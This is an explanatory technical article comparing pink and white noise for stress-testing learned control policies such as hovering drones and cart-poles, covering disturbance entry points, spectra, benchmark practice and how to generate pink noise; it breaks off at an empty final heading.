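# Pink noise and white noise in robustness tests of learned control policies

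## Learned control policies, disturbances and noise

A control policy is a function that maps a machine's measurements to its next action. A training algorithm fits a learned policy, usually a neural network, to simulated or recorded experience. Before trusting a learned policy on hardware, testers often add noise to the machine's sensors, its motors or the forces acting on it, and look for the noise level at which the policy fails. They usually use white noise, which takes a new random value at every time step. Winds and sensor errors often change much more slowly. Pink noise is a random signal with more of its power in slow variations, so it might reveal failures that white noise of the same strength does not.

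A drone holding its position in gusts is a complete example of the problem. Al Tasim and Sun (2026) point out in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* that a hovering drone must tilt against the wind to stay in place. The tilt is constant in a steady wind but must increase and then decrease as a gust passes. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) trained neural networks to keep a simulated 0.83 kg racing drone hovering one metre above the ground in winds of up to 12 m/s. The policy receives an observation and sets the speeds of the four motors thirty times a second. The observation contains no wind measurement, so the policy can detect a gust only by the effect it has already had on the drone.

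The motor speeds move the drone, and the drone's new position and tilt determine the next observation. This arrangement is a closed loop. In symbols, with $s_t$ for the state of the system at step $t$, $o_t$ for the observation, $a_t$ for the action, $\pi$ for the policy and $f$ for the physics:

$$a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Because of the loop, an error at one step changes the input at the next, and errors can die out or build up. Some policies carry a memory from step to step, so their actions also depend on earlier observations.

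Huang's policies come from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts the policy towards actions that brought higher rewards. Huang used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each shift small, and each training run lasted a million steps. The main alternative is imitation, in which a policy learns to reproduce a teacher's actions. *RAPTOR* (2025) describes a drone policy with memory that learned this way from teacher policies, in sequences of 500 steps, or five seconds of flight.

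In a stress test, the tester freezes the trained policy, injects a disturbance and counts failures. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, tested policies saved after a million training steps by adding noise to their observations.

### Where a disturbance enters

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi et al., 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, groups disturbances by where they enter the control loop: the observation, the action or the environment. It allows any distortion at each point, the simplest being the addition of an unwanted signal $d_t$.

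A disturbance on the observation corrupts what the policy receives and leaves the machine itself alone:

$$a_t = \pi(o_t + d_t)$$

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) added errors to the measurements of a cart-pole, a cart on a rail that has to keep a hinged pole upright. The errors affected all four measured quantities: the cart's position, the pole's angle, and the speed of each.

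A disturbance on the action comes between the command and its execution:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\; a_t + d_t)$$

On the cart-pole, this was an extra sideways force on the cart. Some tests include the limits of the motors. The action-noise test in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* clips the noisy action to the range from −1 to 1, so when the policy already commands full power, noise that would push it further has no effect.

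A disturbance on the forces or dynamics acts on the body directly:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\; a_t,\; d_t)$$

Disturbances to the dynamics include outside forces, such as wind on a drone or the taps that Glossop and colleagues applied to the top of the pole. They also include changes to the machine itself, such as a heavier body. Testers can combine types of disturbance, and *Fuz-RL* (2026) includes a setting that disturbs observations, actions and dynamics at once.

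Glossop and colleagues found that their policies were more robust to disturbances on actions than to disturbances on observations or dynamics. A comparison between two kinds of noise therefore has to apply both to the same one of these.

With wind there is a further complication. In Huang's simulator the drag force is

$$\mathbf{F} = -C_D \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{4} \omega_i\Big) R^{\top} (\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{w})$$

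where $C_D$ is a drag coefficient, the $\omega_i$ are the rotor speeds, $R$ describes the drone's orientation, $\mathbf{v}$ is its velocity and $\mathbf{w}$ is the wind's. The rotor speeds are what the policy controls. So the same gust pushes harder on a drone whose policy happens to be spinning its rotors faster, and two winds of equal variance need not produce forces of equal variance. Mass matters even more. By Huang's estimate, an 8 m/s wind accelerates the racing drone at about 0.5 m/s² and a 27-gram drone at about 8 m/s², which is close to the acceleration of gravity. "The same disturbance" means little until the tester says where in the loop the measurement applies.

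### The same values in a different order

The marginal variance of a disturbance is its variance at a single time step, over many repeated episodes. It measures strength and ignores order. With $\mu$ for the mean and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over episodes:

$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(d_t - \mu)^2\big]$$

Autocorrelation measures what the variance leaves out, namely how closely the signal resembles itself $k$ steps later:

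$$\rho(k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(d_t - \mu)(d_{t+k} - \mu)\big]}{\sigma^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relation. Two sequences of eight numbers show how far the two measures can come apart:

| Sequence | Values | Variance | Autocorrelation at one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1 | 1 | −0.14 |
| B | +1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1 | 0.71 |

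For sequences this short, the variance is an average over the eight values, and the autocorrelation is an average over the seven neighbouring pairs. Both sequences contain four +1s and four −1s, so their histograms are identical.

A machine could respond differently to the two sequences. Suppose each number is a push on a frictionless puck that starts at rest, so that each push changes the puck's speed by that amount and the puck then moves for one step. The puck ends 6 units from its starting point under sequence A and 16 units away under sequence B, because B's first four pushes all build up speed in one direction before the next four cancel it. This puck has no controller, though. A competent policy would push back, and it would have more time to do so under B, where the pushes keep the same direction for longer. The example therefore shows that order can matter, but not which order is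 worse for a controlled machine.

The power spectral density presents the information in the autocorrelation by frequency. It describes how much of the variance comes from slow oscillations and how much from fast ones. For a signal with one value every $\Delta t$ seconds:

$$S(f) = 2\sigma^2 \Delta t \Big[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \rho(k)\cos(2\pi f k \Delta t)\Big]$$

The frequency $f$ runs from zero to half the sampling rate, the highest frequency a sampled signal can represent. The area under the curve equals $\sigma^2$, so two signals with equal marginal variance have equal areas under their curves, and the curves differ only in how that area is distributed over frequency.

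### White noise, AR(1) noise, drift and offsets

White noise has $\rho(k) = 0$ for every $k$ other than zero, so the sum in the last formula vanishes and the spectrum is flat, with equal power in every hertz. White noise need not be Gaussian. A sequence of fair coin flips, for example, is white because the flips are uncorrelated, but it isn't Gaussian, because that term describes how often each value occurs. Papers on robustness often write "Gaussian noise" for noise that is both Gaussian and white.

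White noise injected at every control step puts little of its variance into slow disturbances. Huang's policies act at 30 Hz, so the variance is spread evenly from 0 to 15 Hz. Only one fifteenth of it lies below 1 Hz, where gusts of a second or longer have most of their power. If the controller ran twice as fast and the noise kept the same variance, that share would halve.

AR(1) noise is the simplest way to give a signal some memory. Each value is a fixed fraction $\varphi$ of the last one plus a fresh random draw. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a paper on imitation learning, uses a version whose scaling keeps the variance constant:

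$$d_t = \varphi\, d_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\varphi^2}\;\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is white noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If $d_{t-1}$ also has variance $\sigma^2$, then $d_t$ has variance $\varphi^2\sigma^2 + (1-\varphi^2)\sigma^2 = \sigma^2$. The autocorrelation at lag $k$ is $\varphi^k$, which decays exponentially with a single correlation time, $\tau = -\Delta t / \ln \varphi$. A tester can therefore increase $\varphi$ to lengthen the correlation time without changing the variance of the disturbance.

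*CubeDAgger* calls this AR(1) signal red noise, which is a common but loose usage. The spectrum of red noise in the strict sense keeps rising as $1/f^2$ towards low frequencies, whereas the spectrum of AR(1) noise levels off below a frequency set by its correlation time. Pink noise has a $1/f$ spectrum and no single correlation time.

Huang's most realistic wind came from a fluid simulation of the lower atmosphere. Near the hovering height, its fluctuations had a correlation time of about 3.6 seconds, or more than a hundred control steps at 30 Hz. AR(1) noise would need a $\varphi$ of about 0.991 to have the same correlation time. White noise at 30 Hz would give the drone a new wind at every step, unrelated to the last.

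Drift is an error that changes slowly compared with the controller's time step. Sensors often have both drift and fast noise. Al Tasim and Sun's simulated satellite-positioning receiver has a position noise of 0.7 metres plus a bias that wanders like a random walk.

A persistent offset stays constant for the whole episode. A fan blowing steadily at a drone approximates one. In *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026), a small Crazyflie drone starts half a metre from a fan, flies to a point 1.9 metres downstream and has to stay there. The controller estimates the push of the air along with the drone's state. With learned parameters, it reduced the steady position error to zero. Two hand-tuned versions also resisted the wind, but they responded more slowly and kept some error throughout the flight.

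The AR(1) formula produces white noise when $\varphi$ is 0 and a persistent offset when $\varphi$ is 1, because the first value then repeats until the episode ends. If that first value is drawn from the same distribution as the white noise, the offset has the same marginal variance. Pink noise lies between these two extremes, since it mixes slow and fast variation.

Past values of correlated noise, unlike those of white noise, carry useful information about the next value. A controller that can extract this information may cancel part of the disturbance before it does harm. According to *Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Beyond i.i.d. Noise* (2026), work on control under non-white noise in continuous time goes back to the 1960s. In that paper's setting, the controller cannot observe the noise directly and has to infer it with a filter, an algorithm that estimates hidden quantities from a history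 of measurements. A policy with memory could in principle learn to do something similar, but one that acts only on the latest observation has much less information to use, unless that observation happens to reveal the disturbance.

### What counts as a failure

Researchers measure robustness failures in at least three ways, and these do not always agree.

The mildest effect is lost return, a drop in the total reward over an episode. Glossop and colleagues gave each step a score that is highest when the system is at its goal and decreases as the system or the control input moves away from its target. They divided the total by the number of steps in the episode, up to 250, and averaged the result over 25 episodes. Because of that division, a run that ends early loses nothing for the steps it never reached, so a fall can look less bad than it is.

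Crossing a safety limit is a clearer criterion. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall et al., 2021) defines each limit as a function of the state and control input whose value must stay at or below zero at every step. In its traditional version of the cart-pole task, the episode ends as soon as the pole leans beyond a set angle.

The crudest criterion is whether the drone crashes. Huang counted a crash whenever the drone touched the ground, tilted more than 60 degrees or left its permitted space. The rules were the same for every controller and were set before the experiment. The failure rate is the share of episodes that end in a crash.

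Detecting a small difference in failure rates requires many episodes. Huang's policies trained without wind crashed in 3 of 50 episodes (6 percent) in still air and 5 of 50 (10 percent) in the most realistic turbulence. The standard error of each rate is about four percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. Average position error was 0.31 metres in both conditions, so it shows no difference either.

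### The question

When Glossop and colleagues replaced white noise with a step, a disturbance that switches on early in the episode and stays on, performance fell much more steeply, and even small steps seriously degraded it. This suggests that lasting disturbances are more harmful, but the result may not carry over to pink noise, because a step is nearly a persistent offset and lacks pink noise's mixture of time scales.

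In Huang's tests, by contrast, the structure of the wind hardly mattered for the racing drone, which had power to spare. Crash rates stayed between 0 and 14 percent whether the wind consisted of isolated gusts, standard statistical turbulence or the output of the fluid simulation. But none of those winds was white noise, so the experiment cannot show what a white-noise test would have missed.

Pink noise is already popular in reinforcement learning for a different purpose. *Fade to... Red?* (2026) describes it as the recommended default for exploration, the randomness added during training to help a policy discover better actions. That recommendation concerns how well policies learn and gives little information about when a trained policy fails.

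No published study seems to have directly tested whether pink noise causes failures in a trained policy that white noise does not. The test would keep the task, the entry point and the definition of failure fixed, with many episodes run under each kind of noise at the same marginal variance $\sigma^2$, and would be repeated for a range of variances. Any difference in failures would have to exceed what chance allows. For the effect to be systematic, it would also have to recur across policies, machines and entry points, since a single drone might happen to be sensitive to slow pushes.

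## What current robustness tests inject

### Fresh draws at every step

Robust Gymnasium, the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, offers two kinds of random noise by default. One is Gaussian, with a mean and spread that the tester chooses, and the other is uniform between two limits. Both are white noise around their mean.

Robust Gymnasium calls the code that injects a disturbance a disruptor. Its observation disruptor can distort the reward as well as the measurements. Reward noise can mislead an algorithm during training, but it doesn't belong in a stress test of a finished policy, which takes no reward as input. The environment disruptor changes the simulated machine and its surroundings. The code on the benchmark's *Environment Disruptor* page defines noise by a mean and a sigma, and Robust Gymnasium draws joint damping and friction from uniform ranges.

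Testers can add noise during both training and testing, or during testing only. Only the second method shows how a policy handles a disturbance it has never encountered. Gu and colleagues found that on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, performance fell faster as noise increased if the policy had trained without noise. But training with noise does not always help. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) reports that cart-pole policies generally did best when trained without disturbances, even in tests with white noise.

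Noise described as "random" can include a constant offset. For testing standard algorithms, Gu and colleagues suggest, among other settings, uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8, which has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.03. If a tester adds this noise at every step, the offset accounts for 0.25 of the disturbance's mean square of 0.28, or about nine tenths.

Gu and colleagues also vary how often the disruptor acts, which they call the "frequency" of a disturbance. On a four-legged robot, observation noise every 50 steps lowered the reward more than the same noise every 100 steps. This gives little evidence about how the effects of slow and fast noise differ, because acting twice as often also doubles the average power.

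The benchmark does have some smoothly varying disturbances. In one set of tasks, gravity and wind follow a sine wave:

$$g = 14.715 + 4.905\,\sin(0.5\,i), \qquad w = 1.0 + 0.2\,\sin(0.5\,i)$$

Gravity therefore swings between its normal value on Earth and twice that. It is unclear whether $i$ counts episodes, as labeled in the code, or training steps, as described in the text. If it counts episodes, gravity and wind stay constant within each episode and complete a cycle in about 13 episodes. If it counts steps, a cycle takes about 13 steps. Either way, all the variation is at a single frequency, whereas pink noise spreads its power over many. A robust learning algorithm called OMPO did much worse in these changing conditions than in fixed ones, but it was still training under them, so the result does not show how a fixed policy would perform.

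### How much damage white noise does

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, tabulated the benchmark's HalfCheetah results for PPO. The policies trained without noise and then met zero-mean Gaussian noise in testing:

| Noise during testing | Standard deviation | Return | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
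| None | – | 5751 | – |
| On observations | 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| On observations | 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| On actions | 0.10 | 3790 | 34% |
| On actions | 0.15 | 3072 | 47% |

White noise on the observations already removes most of the return at a standard deviation of 0.10, so pink noise at that level could not reduce the return much more than white noise does. Comparing the two would require much smaller disturbances, at which the policy still works under at least one of them. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* used a more suitable range for its Gaussian noise, from 0.02 to 0.10 in steps of 0.02.

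The table does not show that observation errors are inherently worse than action errors. Wibowo and colleagues point out that equal standard deviations do not necessarily cause equally strong changes at different entry points. Errors of 0.10 in a joint angle and in a motor command are different physical quantities. The returns also do not give a failure rate, since a HalfCheetah episode runs to its full length even if the robot ends up on its back.

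Repeating the test with pink noise also requires knowing whether 0.10 is a variance or a standard deviation. Gu and colleagues call the Gaussian's second parameter a variance when they define the noise, but a standard deviation when they report the experiment. If 0.10 is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.32 instead of 0.10.

Wibowo and colleagues draw a broader lesson from this and other benchmarks: a policy that withstands one change may fail under another, even when both affect the same part of the system. They sort changes by which of five parts of a single interaction step they alter:

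$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s, o)\,p(s' \mid s, a)\,p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

Here $s$ is the state, $o$ the observation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward. The factors describe the initial state, the sensors, the way the policy runs, the physics and the reward. Noise on an action counts as a change to the physics, because $a$ is the command before noise is added.

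Wibowo and colleagues' clearest example comes from a driving simulator. SVEA, a method for learning from camera images, scored about 8 percent above its training reference after a mild change in weather and lighting, and about 96 percent below it on unfamiliar road layouts. In this scheme, both count as changes to the initial state. The percentages are approximate because they read the reference scores off published graphs.

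The experiment did not test noise with different time structures, but the warning also applies to such noise. Good performance under white noise is weak evidence about performance under pink noise, though it gives no reason to expect failure either.

### Five disturbances at once

A larger test mixes white noise with disturbances that last. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, ran 102 simulated control tasks with five disturbances after training had finished:

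- Gaussian noise on the observations, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent of each signal's own spread
- Gaussian noise on the actions, with a standard deviation of 0.005
- one or two sudden kicks to the machine's velocity per episode
- a change in gravity, set by a parameter of 0.05, that lasts for the whole episode
- a "sustained force" that is active at any given step with probability 0.15

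The controllers were versions of TD-MPC2, which tests hundreds of action sequences in a learned physics model before each action. Goh and colleagues also trained a small, fast network to imitate this planner, and built a system that uses the network in familiar situations and the planner in unfamiliar ones.

With all five disturbances active, the planner's average return on 39 tasks from the DMControl suite fell from 820 to 616, a loss of 25 percent. The small network on its own lost 35 percent. The planner's success rate fell from 84 to 51 percent on the 50 robot-arm tasks of Meta-World and stayed at 40 percent on ten tasks with simulated muscles.

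Goh and colleagues report only the combined setting, so these comparisons show how the mixture affects a controller and which controller handles it better, but not how much of the loss comes from persistence. The gravity change lasts the whole episode, while the kicks are brief and the Gaussian noise is white. The disturbances may also interact, for example if a kick is harder to recover from under stronger gravity. The action noise is a twentieth of the smaller level on HalfCheetah, so it may have contributed little, but only separate runs could confirm that.

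Even the sustained force may be less persistent than its name suggests. If each step decides independently whether the force is active, an average burst lasts only about 1.2 steps. Suppose that the force keeps the same size $F$ and direction throughout an episode. Its average is then $0.15F$ and its mean square is $0.15F^2$, so the constant part accounts for

$$\frac{(0.15F)^2}{0.15F^2} = 15\%$$

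of the mean square. The other 85 percent is white switching. To isolate persistence, a tester could run the same force in one long block, active for the same number of steps.

### Steps, pulses and waves

Other tests deliberately shape the disturbance over time. In safe-control-gym, Yuan and colleagues provide repeatable disturbances for the control inputs, the measurements and the machine's inertial properties, such as its mass. A tester can therefore give two policies exactly the same disturbance.

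Glossop used the suite to compare white noise with four other signals on the cart-pole: a step, a two-step pulse, a sawtooth wave and a triangle wave. The policies were trained without disturbances, with four learning algorithms that included PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC).

Glossop and colleagues found that steps did more harm than white noise, but this result is hard to interpret because they did not match the strength of the signals. They adjusted the range of each disturbance by hand until the policies began to fail. Two of the cases they illustrate are close in strength, though. All four algorithms coped well with white noise on the actions, illustrated at a standard deviation of 4 newtons. Under a constant push of 4.5 newtons, which has a mean square only about a quarter larger, the SAC policy failed and the PPO policy kept the pole up. This hints that the persistence of the push mattered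 for SAC, but the PPO result suggests the opposite, and these are single illustrated cases.

Duration seemed to matter more for observations. A two-step pulse had no effect on any of the policies, even at very high values, whereas a sawtooth error quickly made all of them fail. But the sawtooth continues throughout the episode, so it delivers far more disturbance in total. It probably also contains an offset. A wave that rises from zero to $A$ and drops back has an average of $A/2$, and that constant part makes up three quarters of its mean square. The experiment therefore does not show whether the policies failed because of slow variation, a constant error, or the larger total disturbance.

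By contrast, the sawtooth hardly affected PPO when applied to actions. Large enough pulses on the actions or the pole could still cause sudden failures, so even a brief disturbance can be dangerous.

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* is closer to usual practice. It tests eight simulated tasks with Gaussian noise on observations and actions, and separately multiplies the robot's body mass by a constant between 0.25 and 1.75. It uses 20 training runs per method and 30 test episodes per run, enough to detect fairly small differences. The paper also includes a random signal whose next value can depend on the last, but only as extra, irrelevant inputs to the policy. The real measurements stay accurate in that experiment, so it tests whether a policy can ignore a distraction.

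### Why white noise became the default

Papers give only brief reasons for using white noise. Gu and colleagues mention the random noise in sensors and hardware, and Glossop wanted to imitate the natural noise a machine encounters. The practical advantages probably matter at least as much. Zero-mean Gaussian white noise has one parameter, its standard deviation, and takes one line of code to generate. Another laboratory can repeat the test if it knows the standard deviation, the control rate and where the noise is added. For correlated noise, it would also need the spectrum, the frequency range and how the signal starts.

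White noise also keeps the mathematics simple. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov problem, in which the current state and action are enough to determine the probabilities of the next state. If the noise $d$ on an action is an independent draw at every step, with probability density $q(d)$, the disturbed system has new transition probabilities:

$$\tilde{p}(s' \mid s, a) = \int p(s' \mid s, a + d)\, q(d)\, \mathrm{d}d$$

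The right-hand side contains no earlier states or earlier noise, so the problem remains Markov with the same state as before. A policy that uses only the current state can still be optimal.

With AR(1) noise, the last noise value helps predict the next one, so the state has to include it. Pink noise has no single correlation time, so it needs more extra state variables. White noise needs none, which is a good reason for theorists to prefer it but not evidence that real disturbances are white.

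The argument also holds only for noise on actions and forces. Noise on the observations, even white noise, hides the true state from the policy, so earlier observations become useful.

White-noise tests are good at showing whether a policy overreacts to small, rapid measurement errors, which is a problem with cheap sensors. White noise has equal power at every frequency up to half the control rate, so the tester does not have to guess which frequencies a machine is sensitive to. Each episode also contains many independent draws, so no single unlucky value dominates the result.

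The same averaging limits what these tests can reveal about lasting errors. Over the 1,000 steps of a HalfCheetah episode, white noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 has an average of typically only

$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.003$$

A persistent offset from the same distribution would typically be about 0.10, roughly thirty times as large. A policy could pass the white-noise test without ever facing a large, lasting error.

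### Time structure in current test suites

Some software leaves the time structure of the disturbance to the user. pc-gym's *Disturbances* guide, for a suite of process-control tasks, explains how to supply a disturbance, such as a change in inlet temperature, as an array with one value per step. A tester could fill that array with pink noise. But pc-gym includes the disturbance in the state that the policy receives, which makes the task easier than if the disturbance were hidden. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.utils.noise.noise_model*, from a framework for simulated robot learning, has functions for constant bias and uniform noise.

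Wind simulators for drones generate correlated random disturbances. Among the more general tools and tests below, only the pc-gym array could hold pink noise, and the tester would have to generate that noise.

| Suite or test | Entry point | Disturbance | Time structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gu and colleagues | Observation, action, reward | Gaussian or uniform noise | New draw each time the disruptor acts |
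| Gu and colleagues | Environment | Changes in gravity, wind and body shape | Random draws or a sine wave |
| Goh and colleagues | Observation, action | Gaussian noise | New draw at every step |
| Goh and colleagues | Environment | Kicks, gravity change, force | Brief, constant and intermittent |
| Glossop | Observation, action, external force | White noise, step, pulse, two waves | From uncorrelated to constant |
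| *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* | Observation, action | Gaussian noise | New draw at every step |
| *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* | Dynamics | Change in body mass | Constant |
| pc-gym | Process variables | Array from the user | Any |
| Isaac Lab | Simulation data | Constant bias or uniform noise | Constant or random |

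## How pink noise is built and why every octave carries equal power

pc-gym accepts any array of disturbances, but a tester who wants to fill it with pink noise has to generate the numbers first. Besides a standard deviation, this takes a lowest frequency and a rule for how the noise starts, and both choices change the disturbance a policy meets during an episode.

### Equal power in every octave

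Noise with exponent β has the power spectral density

$$S(f) = \frac{c}{f^{\beta}}$$

where $c$ sets the overall strength. An exponent of 0 gives white noise, 1 gives pink and 2 gives red. The names come from light: light with a 1/f spectrum would look pink. Values in between are possible too. López, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, filmed four babies lying on their backs and estimated the exponent of their wrist and ankle velocities. It rose from about 0.69 at 8 weeks of age to 0.88 at 30 weeks.

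An octave is a frequency band whose upper edge is twice its lower edge, such as 1 to 2 Hz. The power of pink noise in the octave that starts at $f$ is the area under the spectrum from $f$ to $2f$:

$$\int_f^{2f} \frac{c}{u}\,du = c\ln(2f) - c\ln f = c\ln 2$$

The power between $f$ and $2f$ does not depend on $f$, so every octave carries the same power. The octave from 10 to 20 Hz is ten times as wide as the one from 1 to 2 Hz, but the spectrum there is a tenth as high.

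For other exponents, each octave is twice as wide as the one below it, and its spectrum is lower by a factor of $2^{\beta}$. It therefore carries $2^{1-\beta}$ times the power, which is twice as much for white noise and half as much for red noise. At 50 control steps a second, white noise has half its power between 12.5 and 25 Hz, where each cycle lasts two to four steps. Another quarter lies between 6.25 and 12.5 Hz.

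Noise with roughly a 1/f spectrum is common. Kasdin (1995), in *Discrete Simulation of Colored Noise and Stochastic Processes*, mentions diodes, oscillators, rainfall and the Dow Jones average. But no signal can have this spectrum all the way down to zero frequency, because its total power would be infinite. Between a lowest frequency $f_{\min}$ and a highest frequency $f_{\max}$, the variance is

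$$\sigma^2 = \int_{f_{\min}}^{f_{\max}} \frac{c}{f}\,df = c\,\ln\frac{f_{\max}}{f_{\min}}$$

which grows without limit as $f_{\min}$ approaches zero. The control rate fixes $f_{\max}$ at half the sampling rate, but the tester has to choose $f_{\min}$. Physics gives little guidance. Kasdin reported in 1995 that nobody had seen natural 1/f noise level off at low frequencies, even in extremely long recordings. Fortunately, the logarithm grows slowly. With the same $c$, a whole year of pink noise at 50 Hz would have only about 3.3 times the variance of a 20-second episode.

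### Adding up waves

The usual way to generate pink noise is to add up many waves of random strength. Timmer and König published the algorithm in *On generating power law noise* (1995), and Felix Patzelt's *colorednoise*, a short Python program, implements it. For an episode of $N$ steps, each lasting $\Delta t$ seconds, the essential steps are:

1. List the frequencies that fit a whole number of cycles into the episode, $f_j = j/(N\Delta t)$, for $j$ from 1 to $N/2$.
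2. For each frequency, draw two independent numbers, $a_j$ and $b_j$, from a standard Gaussian distribution.
3. Multiply both numbers by $f_j^{-\beta/2}$. The exponent here is $\beta/2$ because power is proportional to the square of amplitude.
4. Add up the waves:

$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{N/2} f_j^{-\beta/2}\big[a_j\cos(2\pi f_j t\Delta t) + b_j\sin(2\pi f_j t\Delta t)\big]$$

5. Rescale the sum to the chosen standard deviation:

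$$d_t = \sigma\, y_t \Big/ \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j f_j^{-\beta}}$$

The fourth step is an inverse Fourier transform, which takes almost no time to compute for an episode of ordinary length. Setting β to 0 produces white noise, so one program can generate both kinds of noise for a comparison. Pink and white noise values have the same Gaussian distribution at any single step.

The method has many users outside control. Stingray's *Simulating Light Curves from Power Law Power Spectra*, a tutorial for astronomers, uses the same pairs of Gaussian numbers to simulate the changing brightness of a source in the sky. López and colleagues use an equivalent procedure in which they transform a white noise sequence into its frequency components, scale them and transform back. For a machine with several motors, they generate a separate sequence for each motor.

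Because each wave gets two Gaussian numbers, both its strength and its timing are random. The variance within an episode therefore differs between episodes, as Patzelt points out in the program's documentation, and rescaling sets only the average variance. The differences are much larger for pink noise, because a few slow waves carry much of its power. Over 1,000 steps, the variance within an episode typically deviates from its average by about 19 percent for pink noise and 4 percent for white noise. A tester could remove these differences by dividing the noise in each episode by its own standard deviation, but that would also weaken the noise in the episodes where it is strongest, in which a policy may be most likely to fail.

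To check the result, a tester can estimate the exponent from the generated noise. Taking logarithms turns the spectrum into a straight line:

$$\log S = -\beta \log f + \log c$$

López and colleagues applied this relation to the babies' movements. They split each recording into windows of 1,024 video frames and averaged the spectra of the windows. They then fitted a line to the average between 0.1 and 4 Hz and took the negative of its slope as the exponent.

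### An episode of 1,000 steps

At 50 steps per second, an episode of 1,000 steps lasts 20 seconds. The slowest wave completes one cycle in that time, so its frequency is 0.05 Hz, and the fastest wave's is 25 Hz. This range spans $\log_2 500 \approx 9$ octaves, each with about 11 percent of pink noise's power. In white noise, the slowest octave, from 0.05 to 0.1 Hz, has only 0.2 percent of the power.

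The shares of power below 1 Hz are

$$\text{white: } \frac{1 - 0.05}{25 - 0.05} \approx 4\%, \qquad \text{pink: } \frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{\ln(25/0.05)} = \frac{3.00}{6.21} \approx 48\%$$

The generated signal is a sum of 500 separate waves, and for pink noise the waves at or below 1 Hz carry 53 percent of the total power. The integral gives a smaller share because it starts at exactly 0.05 Hz, the frequency of the strongest wave, and so leaves out the lower half of the band around that wave. For white noise, the two methods differ by less than one percentage point.

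The difference also shows up when someone averages the noise over time. The variance of an average over $n$ steps is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\rho(k)\Big]$$

where $\rho(k)$ is again the autocorrelation. Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues (2022), in *DEP-RL*, used the same kind of sum for many muscles that move one joint. Independent noise in the muscles cancels out as their number grows, but correlated noise need not.

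Averaging over time reduces white noise much more than pink noise. For white noise, every correlation $\rho(k)$ between different samples is zero, so an average over one second, or 50 steps, has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{50}$, or 14 percent of $\sigma$. Pink noise samples are positively correlated, so the average has a standard deviation of 63 percent of $\sigma$. If a position sensor has a typical error of 10 centimetres, averaging its readings for a second would reduce the error to 1.4 centimetres under white noise but only to 6.3 centimetres under pink noise.

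### Choosing the slow end

In the algorithm above, the episode length sets the lowest frequency. Lengthening the episode from 20 to 200 seconds adds slower waves and, if $c$ stays the same, raises the variance by 37 percent. Rescaling can restore the variance, but each octave then contributes about 8 percent of it instead of 11, so the disturbance still differs somewhat from that in the shorter episode.

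A tester can also set a higher cut-off, below which the spectrum is flat. Patzelt's program has an option for this, but its unit is cycles per step, which is easy to confuse with hertz. The documentation's example uses 0.05, which at 50 steps a second is 2.5 Hz, fifty times the frequency of the slowest wave in a 20-second episode. That setting would reduce the share of power at or below 1 Hz from 53 to 12 percent, removing most of the slow variation that distinguishes pink noise from white noise.

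The zero-frequency term is a constant offset added to the whole episode. The five steps above leave it out, so the disturbance averages exactly zero over every episode. If it pushes a drone to the left for the first ten seconds of a 20-second episode, it has to push equally hard to the right, on average, for the last ten.

One version of *colorednoise* keeps the constant term and draws it at random on the same scale as the slowest wave. For 1,000 steps of pink noise, the typical offset is then $0.19\sigma$, about six times the typical offset of white noise of the same length. The constant term also raises the marginal variance about 4 percent above its nominal value.

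Cutting an episode out of a longer sequence produces a larger offset. López and colleagues generate their noise in blocks of 10,000 values and start a new block when one runs out. At 50 Hz, the slowest wave in a block takes 200 seconds, so it changes little within a 20-second episode. A piece of 1,000 steps therefore has a typical offset of $0.47\sigma$, even if the whole block averages zero. Three ways of generating pink noise with the same exponent and nominal variance thus give typical offsets of zero, $0.19\sigma$ and $0.47\sigma$. A policy that cannot correct a constant error could fail at quite different rates under the three methods. Ten successive episodes cut from one block also share its slowest waves, so they are not independent trials.

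Blocks shorter than the episode have the opposite problem. If a tester joins ten separately generated blocks of 100 steps, the slowest wave in each block lasts two seconds, and the noise after a join is unrelated to the noise before it. Averaging the noise over one second then leaves only about a third of the standard deviation, compared with 63 percent for a single sequence of 1,000 steps. Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues avoid joins in *pink noise rl*, a software package for exploration during training, by setting the sequence length to the maximum episode length.

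Even a sequence of the right length has an artefact. All its waves complete whole cycles, so the last value is as closely correlated with the first, 20 seconds earlier, as two neighbouring values are with each other. Kasdin criticises methods that start from a random spectrum for distorting the autocorrelation. One remedy is to generate 2,000 steps and keep half of them, but this brings back a typical offset of about $0.24\sigma$.

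### Generating the noise step by step

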